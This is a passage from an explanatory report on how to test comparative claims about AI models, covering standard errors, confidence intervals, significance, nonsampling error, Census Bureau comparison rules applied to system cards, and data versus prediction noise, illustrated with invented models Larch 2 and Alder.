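# Testing comparative claims about AI models against sampling and nonsampling error

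## What a benchmark score estimates and how it can be wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to measure what a language model can do and to compare models. A run is one attempt by a model at an item or at the whole benchmark. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Usage varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the set of items an "evaluation" and a single attempt at an item a "trial".

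A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and limits used to run it. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that the harness now determines what a score means. The International Network's guidance describes several ways the harness can affect scores. A higher setting for reasoning effort generally raises them. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Two companies that host the same model may run it with different context lengths (the amount of text it can take in at once) or at different numerical precision, and so with different abilities.

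Most readers see these scores in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities and safety tests. It is easy to miss how much a claim adds to the scores behind it. "The model answered 80% of these science questions correctly" reports a result. "The model can answer about 80% of questions like these" is an estimate, because it also covers questions the model wasn't asked. Calling the model "more capable at science than its predecessor" brings in a second score with its own errors, and calling it simply "more capable" generalizes from one subject to many. Claims that a model is "safer" are made in the same way, for example from the share of harmful requests it refuses.

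Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that a score rarely means much without other models' scores to compare it with. He also noted that the industry usually prints the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

### The standard error of a single score

Suppose that a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly. Its score is 80%, and as a record of that run the figure is exact. As an estimate it is uncertain, because the 500 items are only some of those that the benchmark's makers could have written. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite population of similar questions. The quantity of interest is then the model's average score over that whole population, and the observed 80% is an estimate of it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to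 Miller's paper from the company where he works, calls the rest "luck of the draw". (Whether a claim concerns the wider population or only the fixed list of items changes the calculation, as does a model's habit of answering the same item differently on different runs.)

A different 500 items might have given 78% or 81%. The standard error measures this scatter: it is the standard deviation that the score would show over repeated samples. Nobody has to draw the repeated samples, because one sample is enough to estimate it. When each item counts as either right or wrong, the variance of a single item's result is p(1 − p), where p is the share correct. Averaging n independent items divides that variance by n, and the square root turns it back into the units of the score:

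$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Averages of many independent results closely follow a normal distribution, whatever the individual results look like, and 95% of values in that distribution lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 1.8 points gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%.

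Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, halving it takes four times as many items. With 1,000 items it falls to 1.3 points, and halving the original figure takes 2,000. Well-known benchmarks vary widely in size. Miller gives 164 items for HumanEval, a test of Python programming, and 5,000 for the mathematics benchmark MATH. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 3.1 points on HumanEval and 0.6 on MATH, so a two-point lead that would be well within the noise on HumanEval could deserve attention on MATH.

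All of this depends on conditions that cannot be checked with the formula. The University of Edinburgh's *Error bars*, a set of course notes on machine learning, tells students to ask first whether the test cases are independent and whether future inputs will come from the same distribution. Ten questions about one passage, for example, are not independent. And 500 tidy examination questions may be a poor sample of what users will type, in which case the interval describes only performance on examination questions.

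### What a confidence interval means

The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew 500 items and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average, provided that all the assumptions held. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% applies to a long series of intervals, not to any one of them. The interval from 76.5% to 83.5% either contains the true average or does not, so 95% is not the probability that it does.

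Saying that the true average has a 95% chance of lying between 76.5% and 83.5% requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which true averages are plausible. Bayesian statisticians make such assumptions openly and call the result a credible interval. Expecting 95% of future scores to fall inside the interval is another common mistake, because a second sample has its own sampling error. Greenland and colleagues put the chance that the estimate from an equally large second study falls inside the first one's interval at 83%. Even if nothing else had changed, an evaluator who tested the same model on 500 new items should expect a score outside the range from 76.5% to 83.5% about one time in six.

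Even people with scientific training often misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how they interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's methodology, so the 2% figure should be treated with some caution, but the review found similar difficulties in studies with other designs. A developer who reports an interval should not assume that readers will interpret it correctly.

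The confidence level is also a choice. Many of the US Census Bureau's publications use 90% intervals, which extend 1.65 standard errors to either side. At that level, the same 400 correct answers give a range of roughly 77% to 83%. This range is narrower than the 95% interval only because it comes from a method that misses the true value twice as often.

### P-values, significance levels and power

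A significance test examines one particular value, whereas a confidence interval gives a range. Suppose a developer wants to show that the model's true average differs from 75%, a reference figure chosen beforehand. The test starts from the assumption that the true average is 75% and calculates how often samples of 500 items would then give a score at least as far from 75% as the observed one. For a gap of five points, this would happen about 1% of the time. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the tested hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true.

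The p-value is calculated by assuming that the true average is 75% and that only chance was at work, so it is not the probability that the true average is 75% or that chance produced the result. Greenland and colleagues add that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions and does not show which of them failed, which matters a great deal for benchmarks. The true average may differ from 75%, the model may have seen some of the items in training, or the developer may have tried twelve prompts and reported the best.

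The significance level is the cut-off for the p-value, usually 0.05, below which an analyst declares a result "statistically significant". It is the rate of false positives the analyst accepts when there is no true difference. People often confuse it with the p-value, which is calculated from the data, but the analyst has to fix the significance level before seeing the data.

Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a true difference of a stated size exists, and it depends heavily on that size. With 500 items and a 5% significance level, a test of whether the average differs from 75% has a power of about 75% if the true average is 80%, but only about 17% if the true average is 77%. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence of "no difference" when the test had little chance of detecting one.

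Statisticians disagree about the use of statistical significance. Greenland and colleagues consider dividing results into significant and non-significant unnecessary in most scientific settings and often harmful, and they prefer estimates reported with their uncertainty. A 2019 editorial in *The American Statistician* recommended dropping the term "significant". The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* replied that significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, are important tools that researchers should not abandon. This disagreement matters less for claims about models, because both sides want the uncertainty calculated, and a bold figure in a table comes with no such calculation.

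### Sampling error and nonsampling error

The standard error covers one kind of error only. The Census Bureau defines sampling error as the difference between an estimate from a sample and the estimate that the same method would give if the sample took in the entire population. Nonsampling error is the difference between that full-population estimate and the true value. The two add up to the total:

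estimate − true value = (estimate − full-population estimate) + (full-population estimate − true value)

The Bureau wrote these definitions for surveys of people and businesses, and applying them to AI benchmarks is a close analogy. Sampling error arises because an evaluator observes only some of the possible items, or only some of a model's possible answers. Nonsampling error is everything else that can make a score wrong, such as faulty answer keys, lost runs, biased graders or leaked items.

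A complete count shows the difference between sampling and nonsampling error. *Illustrative Examples of Standard* (Moore, Caldwell and colleagues, 2008), a collection of model wordings for Census Bureau reports, includes one for a census that sent its questionnaire to every known wholesale and retail employer. Its figures have no sampling error, because nobody drew a sample, but they still contain errors from misread questions, refusals and keying mistakes.

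An invented case shows what this does to a score. Suppose that a model can truly solve 84% of items of a certain kind, but that the answer key is wrong for 5% of the items. On those items the grader marks the model's correct answers as errors (and, for simplicity, the model's own mistakes never happen to match the faulty key). The average score is then 0.95 × 84%, or 79.8%, almost the 80% of the earlier example. Now let the benchmark grow, with the same share of wrong keys:

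| Items | Standard error | Shortfall from wrong keys | 95% intervals that contain the true 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 points | 4.2 points | about 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points | about 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 4.2 points | practically none |

Doubling the number of items reduces the sampling error but not the error from wrong answer keys. As the last column shows, intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time do so less often as the test set grows, because they narrow around the wrong number. Statisticians call the 4.2 points bias, meaning the difference between the average of an estimate over all possible samples and the true value. An estimate can be both precise and biased. For example, with 5,000 items a typical interval would run from 78.7% to 80.9%, which is narrow but does not contain the true value.

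Moore and colleagues point out that standard errors reflect sampling error and also part of the effect of some nonsampling errors in responses and enumeration. Standard errors do not measure systematic bias, and the full extent of nonsampling error is generally unknown.

Survey statisticians distinguished bias from standard error long before language models existed. *Uncertainties in Statistical Data and Their Relation to the Design and Management* (1961) treated them as separate quantities, each in need of its own operational definition. The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard D3* still sets requirements on measures and indicators of nonsampling error that the Bureau's staff and contractors must follow. The distinction matters for AI because people act on benchmark scores. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, mentions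 decisions about buying and deploying AI systems, and developers consult similar scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Moore and colleagues warn readers of survey reports to be especially careful with results near the margin of significance, where even a small nonsampling error can change whether a difference is significant. In the test against 75%, with 500 items and a 5% significance level, 394 correct answers give a significant result and 393 do not, so one wrong entry in the answer key can change the conclusion.

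## Kinds of comparative claim and what each must show

A test of whether a model's average differs from 75% starts with a written hypothesis. Comparative claims usually reach readers as ordinary sentences, such as "our best model yet" or "no failures in 300 attempts", and readers have to work out the hypothesis themselves. Both of these claims rest on a finite number of items or attempts, but they need different evidence. An evaluator who picks the wrong test can calculate everything correctly and still fail to support the claim.

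Government statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades because they also publish estimates from samples and describe them in prose. The US Census Bureau has unusually detailed written rules for handling it.

### The Census Bureau's rules on comparisons

The *Preface* to the Census Bureau's quality standards mentions a 1974 paper on presenting errors in data as an early example of such guidance. The Bureau completed the current standards in May 2010. All Bureau employees must follow them, as must contractors and others it funds to produce its publications. A manager who cannot comply must request a waiver. The standards do not cover social media posts, but staff may not use these posts to release data or analyses that the Bureau has not already cleared.

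Two of the Census Bureau's statistical quality standards contain rules on comparisons. One of them, *Statistical Quality Standard E1*, requires analysts to have a plan before they start the analysis. Where appropriate, the plan sets out the hypotheses, tests and significance levels. Analysts may update it if the focus of the work changes. They must support any conclusion they draw from a sample with a measure of uncertainty.

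The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard E2* covers the reporting of results in news releases, working papers, conference slides, tables and graphs. Every comparison of estimates from sample data must include a margin of error, a confidence interval, a p-value or a similar measure. Authors must use the same significance level throughout a product. That level is 0.10 in the Bureau's own publications and news releases, and may be lower in other products, such as working papers.

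Requiring a single significance level prevents developers from choosing a level to suit each result, which would be easy in AI reporting. Suppose a developer finds that a new model is better at programming and worse at refusing harmful requests, each with a p-value of 0.08. The developer could apply a level of 0.10 to the first result and 0.05 to the second, then announce the gain and dismiss the loss as noise.

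The text must also make clear whether each comparison is significant. An author can give a p-value for each comparison or say whether the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Alternatively, the author can state once that all comparisons were tested and are significant at the 10% level unless otherwise noted, and then note any exceptions.

Authors may still mention a difference that is not significant if they label it as such. In a Census Bureau example, sales of nondurable goods were down 0.6%, with a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. The interval runs from a fall of 1.4% to a rise of 0.2%. Because it includes zero, authors must add a footnote stating that there is insufficient evidence of any actual change.

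The Census Bureau was once stricter. *Dissemination of Census and Survey Data Products* (Moore, Caldwell and colleagues, 2009), an older standard numbered S17, allowed authors to state a non-significant change only for certain listed data items. An appendix to the Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standards* (2013) kept a similar restriction, with an exception for news releases on listed economic indicators such as monthly retail sales, although the main text called only for a label.

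Labelling nonsignificant differences seems a better practice for AI developers to copy than omitting them. If an old model refused 96% of harmful requests and its successor refuses 94%, the difference may not be statistically significant, but the refusal rate may still have dropped. Readers are better off with both figures and a label than with neither figure.

The Census Bureau keeps revising these texts. It last updated its web page for E1 in October 2021 and its pages for E2 and the glossary in December 2021. It updated the landing page for its *Statistical Quality Standards* in May 2026. That page points to the latest release, so anyone who wants to adopt the wording should start there.

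### Direct and implied comparisons

In the Census Bureau's *Glossary*, a direct comparison is "a statement that explicitly points out a difference between estimates". "Larch 2 scores higher than Alder" would be one, if Larch 2 and Alder were language models. (Both are invented, as are all the AI examples below.)

An implied comparison is one that readers might infer, because two estimates stand close together or because the discussion makes it likely that readers will compare them. The Census Bureau sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

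- The estimates describe similar groups that it makes sense to compare.
- They are of the same type, for example both percentages.
- The groups differ in only one characteristic. Teenage males and teenage females qualify, but teenage males and adult females do not.
- The estimates are close enough together for a reader to connect them.

Two estimates always count as an implied comparison if they meet the first three conditions and appear in the same paragraph, but never if they appear in different sections of a report.

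The Census Bureau applies the same requirement to both kinds. Its *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error* also advises outside users of its data to check for statistical evidence of a difference before making a statement that compares two estimates, even indirectly.

An implied comparison can be easy to overlook. Moore and colleagues give the example of a sentence reporting that median income had risen since 1993 by 17.4% for family households and 14.5% for nonfamily households. The sentence joins the two figures only with "and", but it still needs a footnote because the difference between them is not significant.

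In another of their examples, a report with a blanket statement says that median household income rose to $45,106 in the Northeast, while incomes in the West ($44,744), the Midwest ($44,646) and the South ($38,410) were statistically unchanged from the year before. The author has tested all four changes over time. But the sentence also puts four regional incomes side by side, which makes six pairs, and because of the blanket statement readers may take all six differences to be significant. If only the South differs from the rest, three of the six implied claims are unsupported, and Moore and colleagues require a footnote about the other three regions. A system card would have the same problem if it reported how four models had each improved and gave their current scores in the same sentence.

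The glossary wrongly defines statistical significance as a p-value that "exceeds" the agreed level, but the p-value must fall below it. The Bureau's Standard E1 correctly calls for a statement that the difference is not significant when the p-value is above 0.10.

### Applying the definitions to AI documents

The Bureau has no authority over AI developers, and no developer appears to have committed to rules of this kind. The Bureau does not apply its categories to system cards; this report does so by analogy. Most of the analogy works well. Two models tested on the same benchmark are similar "groups", and two accuracy percentages are estimates of the same type.

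The condition about a single characteristic is harder to apply. Two models' results differ only in the model if both ran with the same harness, but if one model also had a search tool or a higher setting for reasoning effort, the results differ in two ways and, on a strict reading, there is no implied comparison. Readers will compare the scores anyway. A significance test would not help them much, because it could show only that one combination of model and harness did better than another. They need a clear statement of how the harnesses differed or, better, a second run with the same harness for both.

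Tables are the other difficulty. Under the Census Bureau's definition, estimates in a table are not implied comparisons, although a table that shows the difference between two estimates makes a direct one. This is sensible for a statistical agency, whose tables may hold thousands of figures for readers to use as they wish. A results table in a launch announcement typically serves a narrower purpose. If the developer bolds the best score in each row, it seems reasonable to treat the bolding as a comparison, though this goes further than the Bureau does. The glossary entry does not extend the exception to charts, and a bar chart with the developer's own model in a bright colour and its rivals in grey invites comparison just as strongly.

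The Census Bureau has one rule on marking results in tables that developers could adopt unchanged. Authors need not mark significant differences, but if they mark any, they must mark all of them in every table. A developer who put asterisks beside significant improvements would then have to put them beside significant declines too.

### Eight kinds of claim

The table sorts the comparative claims that a system card or launch announcement might make, and includes plain description for contrast. "True average" means the average over all the items the claim is about.

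| Kind of claim | Example | What the author is committed to | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between models | "Larch 2 outscores Alder on science questions." | Larch 2 has the higher true average. | A test or interval for the difference, from the same items and comparable harnesses |
| Change from a predecessor | "Larch 2 solves 81% of the problems, up from 76% for Larch 1." | The true average has risen. | The same, with the old model run again if the items or harness have changed |
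| Implied comparison in a table or chart | A row with scores of 81%, 79% and 78%, the first in bold | The model in bold has a higher true average than the other two. | A test against each of the others, or a note that the lead may be due to chance |
| Rank | "Larch 2 is state of the art in programming." | No rival has an equal or higher true average. | Comparisons with all serious rivals, with an allowance for their number |
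| Parity | "Larch 2 is on par with Alder." | Any difference is too small to matter. | An interval for the difference that lies within a margin fixed in advance |
| Position relative to a threshold | "Larch 2 scores below the level that calls for extra safeguards." | The true average is below the threshold. | A confidence limit that also lies below the threshold |
| No failures observed | "Larch 2 never revealed private data in testing." | Failures are rare enough to be acceptable. | The number of attempts, and an upper limit for the failure rate |
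| Plain description | "Larch 2 answered 405 of the 500 items correctly." | The record of the run is accurate. | The record itself |

Claims of difference, change and rank need enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that there is no difference. A claim of parity has to rule out a difference large enough to matter, and failing to detect a difference on a small benchmark does not do this. For a threshold claim, the developer has to rule out a true average below the threshold to show that a model is good enough, or above it to show that the model is not dangerous.

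A claim of change also depends on the measure. In another example from Moore and colleagues, the Bureau reported that the official US poverty rate fell from 12.6% in 2005 to 12.3% in 2006, but the number of people in poverty in 2006, 36.5 million, was not statistically different from the number in 2005. "Poverty fell" would therefore have been too vague to check. "Larch 2 is better at programming than Larch 1" is similarly vague if the developer measures both the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt and the share it solves within ten attempts, because one may rise significantly and the other may not.

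Some claims compare changes. Real income per head rose by 31.8% for Black Americans between 1993 and 2000. A report that Moore and colleagues use as an example describes this increase as larger than those for non-Hispanic White and Hispanic Americans, but not statistically different from the one for Asians and Pacific Islanders. Each of these comparisons is a claim about the difference between two increases and needs its own test. Suppose a developer writes that a new model "improved most in mathematics". It isn't enough to show that only the mathematics score rose significantly, because the difference between a significant rise of six points and a non-significant rise of five may be due to chance.

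### When description becomes a claim

Plain description needs no test, so authors could avoid the testing rules by presenting a comparative claim as description. Moore and colleagues allow authors to describe data without a test when testing is impractical or impossible, provided they neither state nor imply an inference that the data cannot support.

Their example is a news item reporting that about one in eight single-family homes in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was worth $1 million or more in 2000, "the highest proportion in the nation among large cities". San Francisco followed with 7.0%, Pasadena with 4.7% and Los Angeles with 3.8%. The next six cities were "in the neighborhood of 3 percent", and a note in the table said that the estimates might not differ significantly from one another.

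The treatment of those six cities is a good example because it gives readers a fair idea of the figures without ranking the cities. The sentence about Cambridge is harder to defend as description, because "the highest proportion" is a rank, and elsewhere in the same document Moore and colleagues allow ranks only after suitable statistical procedures. The gap between roughly 12% and 7% may well have been large enough to pass a test, but readers of the news item could not know that. An AI developer could follow the six-city example by writing that several models "scored around 80%" without ranking them.

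System cards may also describe tests that produce no usable score, such as a week in which a few outside experts try to make a model misbehave and then report their impressions. When a working paper or professional paper includes qualitative findings like these, the Census Bureau requires the author to explain why the methods do not support statistical testing and to state how far the findings extend to wider populations. If system cards followed this rule, the claim "The experts found Larch 2 harder to manipulate than Larch 1" would need a sentence explaining, for example, that there were only six experts, that the developer chose them, and that they knew which model they were testing.

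### A launch announcement, sentence by sentence

An invented announcement shows how quickly the kinds of claim pile up:

> Larch 2 is our most capable model yet. It solves 81% of the problems in a 500-item programming benchmark, up from 76% for Larch 1. On graduate-level science questions, it is on par with Alder. Larch 2 refuses 97% of harmful requests. Alder's developer reports a refusal rate of 94%. Larch 2's score on our hacking tests is below the level at which our policy requires extra safeguards. In 300 attempts, our testers never got it to reveal a user's private data. It accepts documents of up to 400 pages.

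"Our most capable model yet" is a claim of rank, placing Larch 2 above every earlier model from the same developer in overall capability. The announcement supports this with a comparison against one earlier model on one benchmark. Even if that comparison were beyond doubt, it would support only a claim about programming.

"Up from 76%" is a direct comparison and the easiest claim to check. If the two scores came from independent sets of 500 items, the five-point difference would have a p-value of about 0.054 and a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points. The developer could then print this sentence without a label at the Census Bureau's significance level of 0.10, but not at the more common level of 0.05. If both models answered the same items, the developer could usually get a more precise result from a paired comparison, which uses the item-by-item differences.

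The claim "on par with Alder" comes with no figures. To support it, the developer would have to give both scores and the margin it considers unimportant. Under the Bureau's rules, an author may write that two estimates are "not statistically different", but may not assert that the underlying values are equal.

The two sentences on refusals are hard to classify. Neither contains the word "more" or "safer", but they give adjacent percentages, and it is hard to see why Alder's 94% is quoted except to make Larch 2's 97% look good. But each developer presumably chose its own harmful requests and its own rules for what counts as a refusal. If so, the two figures differ in the test as well as in the model. Under the Bureau's condition about a single characteristic, the sentences would then imply no comparison, and a strict reviewer could let them pass.

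That would be the wrong result, because readers will conclude that Larch 2 is safer. The condition is meant to identify comparisons that make sense, and it works less well when an author has invited one that doesn't. The developer should run both models on the same requests. If it can't, it should warn readers that the figures are not comparable or leave out Alder's figure. A p-value would not make the figures comparable, since a significant difference might only mean that Alder's developer wrote harder requests.

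The sentence about hacking tests is a comparative claim even though it mentions no second model, because it compares a score with a fixed value. An observed score below the threshold is not enough, because the true average may still lie above it, especially if the test had few tasks. The announcement should give the score, the threshold and the confidence limit.

When an announcement says that testers "never got it to reveal a user's private data" in 300 attempts, the relevant figure for future users is the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible. The statement may be a completely accurate record of the attempts, but the announcement uses it to reassure people who will use the model later. The developer should also explain what methods the testers tried, since 300 versions of one trick are weaker evidence than 300 different tricks.

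The 400-page limit is a specification set by the developer, so it involves no sampling. A claim that Larch 2 "understands" documents of that length would be about performance and would need a test.

Suppose the developer adds a blanket statement that all comparisons are significant at the 10% level unless otherwise noted. That would cover the programming result, but it would also commit the developer to much more than it has tested. It would cover the ranking of Larch 2 above all the developer's earlier models and, if readers take the refusal rates as an implied comparison, a significant lead over Alder. An author needs to find and check every comparison in the text before making a blanket statement.

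### The dispute over significance cut-offs

Critics such as Greenland and colleagues object to rules of this kind mainly because evidence comes in degrees, which a cut-off discards. The programming result also illustrates this problem. Larch 2 solved 405 problems and Larch 1 solved 380, which gives a p-value of 0.054. One more correct answer from Larch 2 would have lowered the p-value to about 0.045. At a level of 0.05, the developer could then have announced an improvement without qualification, instead of having to add a footnote. Yet one problem in 500 makes no practical difference to how good the model is or how strong the evidence is.

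The Census Bureau's own rules are partly consistent with the critics' view. In a note to Standard E1, the Bureau describes p-values below 0.01 as strong evidence, those between 0.01 and 0.05 as moderate, and those between 0.05 and 0.10 as weak. It adds that a p-value does not indicate the size of a difference. The scale is better than a plain yes or no, but it only adds cut-offs, so the extra correct answer would move the programming result from "weak" to "moderate".

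Reporting confidence intervals is a better reply. The Census Bureau also requires its publications to give a confidence interval or margin of error beside every key estimate in the text, and a link to the figures elsewhere does not count. Intervals change gradually as the score changes. With 405 correct answers, the 90% interval for Larch 2's improvement is 0.7 to 9.3 points, and with 406 it is 0.9 to 9.5. Either way, readers can see that the improvement could be very small or quite large, which they could not see from the word "significant" alone.

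One weakness of the reply is that the Bureau does not require intervals for key estimates in abstracts, slides, or news releases, except releases on certain economic data. A blanket statement gives readers only the test result for each comparison. Because a launch announcement is closer to a news release than to a statistical report, a developer who followed the Bureau's rules exactly could publish many tested comparisons with few or no intervals. Developers would do better to copy the rule for the Bureau's own publications.

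The cut-off is still useful because authors must decide whether to write "higher", even though evidence comes in degrees. Without a rule fixed beforehand, they will decide case by case and be tempted to use the word more freely for their own models than for their rivals'. They can use a fixed level to choose the wording and report the interval so that readers can judge how much to make of the result. For the programming benchmark, the developer could write, "Larch 2 solved 81% of the problems and Larch 1 solved 76%, a difference of 5 points (90% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.3)."

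## Which questions and which runs a claim is about

The interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points for Larch 2's improvement treats the 500 programming problems as a sample of the problems that the benchmark's makers could have written. If the developer instead cares only about those 500 problems, and both models give the same answers every time, then the improvement over Larch 1 is exactly 5 points, with no uncertainty. Both calculations are correct, but for different questions, and readers of the announcement cannot tell which question the developer meant.

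### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey, et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls a model's performance on a fixed benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark "generalized accuracy."

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of general knowledge). They also used simulated data. They compared three methods:

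- The simple average uses the mean result over all items, with the ordinary standard error.
- The regression-free method also averages the item scores, but it uses several runs per item and calculates the uncertainty differently for the two kinds of accuracy.
- A generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, estimates how able each model is and how difficult each item is, and derives the accuracy from these.

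In the simplest GLMM, the probability p that model j answers item i correctly depends on the model's ability a and the item's difficulty d:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$$

The analyst assumes that the difficulties follow a normal distribution, and uses the tested items to estimate how widely they spread.

All three methods gave similar accuracies, but their intervals differed. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, charts the results for GPQA-Diamond. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave unnecessarily wide intervals, much wider than those from the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average was valid but had the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the GLMM. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then write "Larch 2 beat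 Alder on this benchmark" but not "Larch 2 is better at science".

The GLMM uses no extra items, so its narrower intervals must come from using the same answers more efficiently and from assuming more about them. Keller and colleagues claim this advantage for well-specified models. An analyst who assumes the wrong distribution of item difficulties may get an interval that is too narrow, though a GLMM does provide some ways to check its assumptions.

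### Data noise and prediction noise

The two accuracies need different error bars because a score varies for two reasons. Some items are harder than others, so a different set of items would give a different score. A model may also answer the same item correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. By the law of total variance they add up:

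total variance = variance across items of the expected score + average variance within items

For items that are either right or wrong, let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering item i correctly and p̄ the average of these chances. The law becomes:

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

This holds because the first term on the right equals E[pᵢ²] − p̄² and the second equals p̄ − E[pᵢ²], so the E[pᵢ²] terms cancel. The average score therefore determines the total but not how it divides between the two terms. In an example from NIST's summary, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, results varied more from question to question but were more consistent on any one question. With equal averages, more variance between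 questions has to mean less variance within questions.

Suppose that three models each average 80% on a benchmark of 500 items. One always solves the same 400 items and always fails the other 100. Another always solves 300 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 200. The last has an 80% chance on every item. The standard errors below are in percentage points, for the fixed list of 500 items and for the wider population:

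| Model | Data variance | Prediction variance | Fixed list, 1 run | Population, 1 run | Fixed list, 10 runs | Population, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answers | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Certain on 300 items | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Same chance on every item | 0 | 0.16 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When a claim is about the fixed list of questions, its uncertainty comes only from the prediction variance, divided by the number of items and the number of runs. A claim about the population also has uncertainty from the data variance, which more runs do not reduce. The familiar 1.8 points is right for a population claim about any of these models after one run. It can be far too large for a claim about the fixed list, which is why the simple average did badly on benchmark accuracy.

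Wang gives a case in which repeated runs do not help. Two models take a test of 100 true-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. The lead is always two, so an evaluator who measures noise by rerunning the test will find none. But two answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin would also get the same scores each time they were graded. The number of correct answers on such a sheet has a standard deviation of five, and two independent sheets would differ by at least two correct answers about 83% of the time. The lead is therefore almost no evidence of which model would do better on other questions, even though it is repeatable.

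Making a model more predictable by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its answers, does not remove this problem. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller shows how this can happen using an idealized true-false test in which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The prediction variance falls to zero, but the data variance triples to 1/4.

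Some published error bars nevertheless reflect only repeated attempts at the same tasks. One example is the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 tasks at a computer's command line. Its published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, and the wider intervals there separated none. Those intervals allow for variation between harnesses as well as between tasks, so the choice of tasks does not account for the whole change. Wang calls intervals based only on reruns incorrect, which seems too strong if the claim is only about those 89 tasks. For a claim about ability, Messing's advice to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty is sound.

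Whether data noise or prediction noise is larger depends on what is measured and how many repeats are averaged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Messing found that differences between items made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, but averaging over eight repeats had already removed most of the prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models are compared on the same items. In that comparison, much of the difficulty that the models share cancels out.

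An evaluator who wants to measure prediction noise should keep the results for each item. Wang recommends calculating the variance within each item across runs, then averaging over the items. Taking the variance of the overall benchmark scores from five runs gives a poor estimate because it uses only five numbers. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of Wang's. Wang's method requires the randomness in each answer to be independent of the randomness in the others.

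### Which runs the claim covers

Anyone making a claim also has to state what kind of future use it is about. On its engineering blog, Indeed (2026) distinguishes a model's expected accuracy on a single call from the result of one future benchmark run, and both from the performance of a system that asks several times and takes a majority vote. For the model in the table that is certain on 300 items, the standard error of its average on the fixed list is 0.4 points after ten runs. The score from one more run would still typically differ from that average by about 1.5 points, because a single run has its own prediction noise.

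Taking a majority vote over several answers changes what a test measures. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a true-false question correctly, a vote over five independent answers will be right about 84% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the vote will be right only about 16% of the time. When a developer tests a model with voting but sells a product without it, the test measures a different accuracy from the one customers will get.

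A claim such as "our new training method produces better models" also covers the models that the method would produce if the developer trained again from a different random start. Comparing two finished models may show that one is better, but testing each of them many times does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

A comparison may also depend on the harness. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They measured reliability as the share of variance in relative scores that reflects lasting differences between the things an evaluator wants to rank. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models.

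Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by only 0.097 at most, because much of the remaining uncertainty came from how few harnesses the evaluators had tried. They had tried only two or three per benchmark on the nine benchmarks from one of the two leaderboards in the study. Results that are good evidence for a customer choosing between two finished products can therefore be poor evidence that one company's model is better than another's.

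### Whether a full benchmark run is a census

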